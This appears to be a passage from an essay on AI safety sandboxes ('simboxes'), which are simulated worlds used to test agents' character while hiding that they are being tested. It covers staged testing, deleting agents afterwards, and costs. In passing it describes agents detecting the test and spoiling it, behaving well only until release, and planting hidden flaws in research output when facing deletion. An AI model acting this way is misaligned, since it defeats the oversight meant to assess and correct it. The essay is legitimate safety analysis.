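The most relevant experiment for a research simbox tested whether vintage models could program. Levine and colleagues gave the models short programs in Python, a modern programming language, and asked for new ones, allowing 100 attempts at each problem. The models did far worse than modern ones but improved slowly with size. Every correct answer was either a single line or a small change to an example. In the best case, talkie was given a program that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places forward, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

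So a model that has read almost nothing about computers can learn a little programming from examples, but it is still very far from being able to do ML research. Larger models may do much better. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Someone could try a similar experiment with *GPT-1905*, a model whose training text stops just before Einstein's special relativity.

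Success at such a test would show that an AI can do important research without knowing what people have discovered since 1911. But an AI that could work out relativity from the physics of that time might also work out other things that the simbox designers had left out, including that somebody built it.

### Real chips without real people

None of the seven designs in the table keeps our computing hardware while leaving out people. Designers could build such a world by giving its computers the same relative speeds as ours and filling it with invented inhabitants. They could generate the learning problems from random numbers, as the AutoML-Zero search did when it found backpropagation.

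This setting weakens premise 3, because the speed of a chip reveals very little about human psychology. With it, agents could look for methods that suit our chips. Cannell describes two such methods that predate the transformer. One runs the same network on many unrelated examples at once, and the other applies the same small set of connections to every part of an image. Both reuse numbers that the chip has already fetched. An agent could see why this helps knowing only that arithmetic is about a thousand times faster than memory.

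The operators could run the agents' programs on real hardware without showing the agents any chip. They could report how long each program took, rounded to reveal less, much as the privacy funnel merges values. Rounding would also hide some of the small timing differences that attackers use to steal encryption keys.

The agents would still know about computers and ML, so they could more easily imagine that they are programs in a test. This world therefore does more to prevent manipulation than to keep the test valid. It is also of little use for improving language models, because they are trained on text from people.

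In a LessWrong discussion of a similar idea, one commenter suggested training an AI on data that mentioned neither humans nor computers, and selling the art and games it made. Another asked whether the AI couldn't deduce that both exist from the rest of the data. The first answered only that it depended on the product, and proposed landscapes full of plants and animals, or new board games that AIs would develop by playing one another. An agent could deduce much less from random numbers than from pictures of landscapes.

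### More realism after each pass

Designers could also test every architecture first in a world that reveals very little, and move it to a more realistic world only after it passes. Cannell expects to begin with historical or fantasy worlds anyway, because he thinks keeping agents' beliefs consistent and unbiased gets harder as a world's technology advances.

Testing in stages exposes fewer dangerous architectures to sensitive facts. Suppose 100 dangerous architectures enter the first stage, and each of the first two stages catches 80% of those that reach it. Only four would reach the third stage, where agents learn about computers and people like us. This weakens premise 4, since a leak does less harm if the agent that receives it has good intentions.

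Extra stages need not add many training runs. If a tenth of 100 architectures pass each stage, three stages take 111 training runs instead of 100. The operators would have to train a new agent for each stage, because an agent that moved from one world to the next would learn that its world can be replaced, which they want to hide from it.

The four survivors are the designs whose faults the early worlds couldn't reveal, so their good record there is weak evidence of how they will treat their new knowledge. Adding one fact at a time would help the operators see which fact changed an agent's behaviour.

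A commenter in another LessWrong discussion described a version of this in which the developers first raise an agent that doesn't know its world is a simulation. If it turns out well, they raise another of the same design in the same world, tell it the truth from the start, and eventually let it out. If the two behaved differently, that would suggest that knowing about the test had changed the second agent. If they behaved equally well, that would be mildly reassuring, although the second might be behaving well only until it was let out.

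Agents would do useful ML research only in the last stage, after their design had passed all the earlier ones. This resembles Cannell's graduation, except that the agent would still be in a sandbox.

### Realistic worlds for agents that are not kept

In a third approach, operators use the most realistic world they can build and discard the agents afterwards. One LessWrong commenter argued that an AI that retains nothing from an evaluation can't learn from it, so the simulation can safely be as accurate as possible. This also weakens premise 4, because the leaked knowledge disappears with the agent. The agents can use real code and papers, so they can make nearly every kind of ML discovery.

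Another commenter replied that if an agent learned it was in a simulation, it could ruin the test of its character long before anyone deleted it. The commenter assumed that the agent's whole life was the test, as in Cannell's plan. The objection is much weaker if the operators only want research from the agent and have already judged its character elsewhere.

For example, they could raise an agent in ignorance, save a copy, and show the running version a real research problem for a few days. They would then delete that version and return to the saved copy, which would have learned nothing from the problem. *Deep Ignorance* gives some reason to think this could work, because its filtered models could use facts supplied in a prompt that they had not learned in training. The paper suggests a similar arrangement for dangerous biology, in which a company keeps the facts in a separate database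 and lets its model consult them only for trusted users.

An agent can still do harm in a few days. While it runs, the operators have to rely on ordinary computer security and carefully inspect anything it sends out. A new learning algorithm could contain a hidden flaw, and an agent that knows it is about to be deleted might have a reason to put one there.

Deletion also doesn't erase what the operators learn. If they run many architectures in a realistic world and keep the designs that behave best, they may favour designs that are good at noticing tests. New agents built from those designs would inherit that tendency even if no agent remembered an earlier test.

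Cannell would rather store agents of moral worth than delete them, and he estimates that storing a mind of about ten terabytes costs roughly $100 a year. A stored agent can't use what it knows until somebody runs it again, so storing it would give the operators most of the benefit of deleting it.

### What ignorance costs

The cost of any of these designs depends on a dispute that Cannell and Millidge never settled. Cannell estimated that the one extra training run would take about 10²⁵ operations and cost under $10 million. He also expressed this as 300 years on one 2022 graphics processor, which implies about 10¹⁵ operations a second at under $4 an hour.

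Those processors reach that speed only when they multiply large matrices. Cannell writes that they are about a thousand times less efficient at running a brain-like network on a single stream of experience, which would raise the price to around $10 billion. His estimate therefore depends on many copies of an agent learning at the same time and sharing one network. He expected an agent to need about twenty years of experience, which a hundred copies could collect in ten or eleven weeks.

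Millidge objected that a simbox would have to regenerate the data that ordinary developers get ready-made from civilisation. He thought this would take at least years of simulated time even if the agents learned as efficiently as people, and much longer with the methods of 2022. He accepted that developers could build one "master-sim" and use its data to test many architectures. But he thought success would depend heavily on the data, so they would need several expensive datasets.

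Cannell answered that the simulation generates an agent's experience as it runs, so nobody has to produce a dataset first. He cited VPT as evidence, an AI that became expert at Minecraft after the equivalent of ten years of play. But VPT learned mostly from videos of people playing, which is the kind of ready-made human data that Millidge said a simbox would lack.

Their disagreement depends on how quickly an agent can learn. By Cannell's conversion, GPT-3's training text was equivalent to about 5,000 years of human experience, or 250 times the twenty years he expects an agent to need. If simbox agents learned no more efficiently than GPT-3, someone would have to write a large library for them.

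If a simulated author writes a million tokens in a lifetime, about as much as eight or ten novels, producing as much text as Talkie's 260 billion training tokens would take 260,000 authors. At $10 million per life, they would cost $2.6 trillion, although authors who shared most of their experience would cost much less.

A modern language model could write the library far more cheaply, and Cannell expects such models to help build his worlds. But then the books would contain much of what those models know about us. Cannell's low estimate therefore requires either agents that learn about as efficiently as people or the kind of leak that worried Millidge.

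The number of agents also affects how much compute the simulation needs. A reviewer of Cannell's post thought a small village would expose many kinds of psychopath, but that only a larger society would show how an agent treats outsiders. The reviewer also worried that an agent might be less ambitious in a world with few resources than in ours. Cannell replied that large populations need almost no extra compute, because training many agents together is the efficient way to use the hardware, and simple game characters can fill the rest of the world.

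Even a cheap simbox would put its owner at a disadvantage against a competitor without one. An AI that knows nothing of our world can't answer customers' questions, write software for them or do most of the other work that companies pay for. In Cannell's plan this limitation lasts only until graduation, when developers train the approved architecture on modern knowledge. But they would have to wait for each new architecture to finish its tests, while a competitor could sell each model as soon as it was ready.

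The reviewer expected the plan to fail by default, either because computing costs would make it uncompetitive or because developers would release their agents after too little testing. Another LessWrong commenter predicted that AI companies would resist simboxes because they want the most capable systems possible. A third suggested that developers share test worlds but compete on the agents they put in them. That would spread the cost of building the worlds, but each developer would still have to accept the delay from testing.
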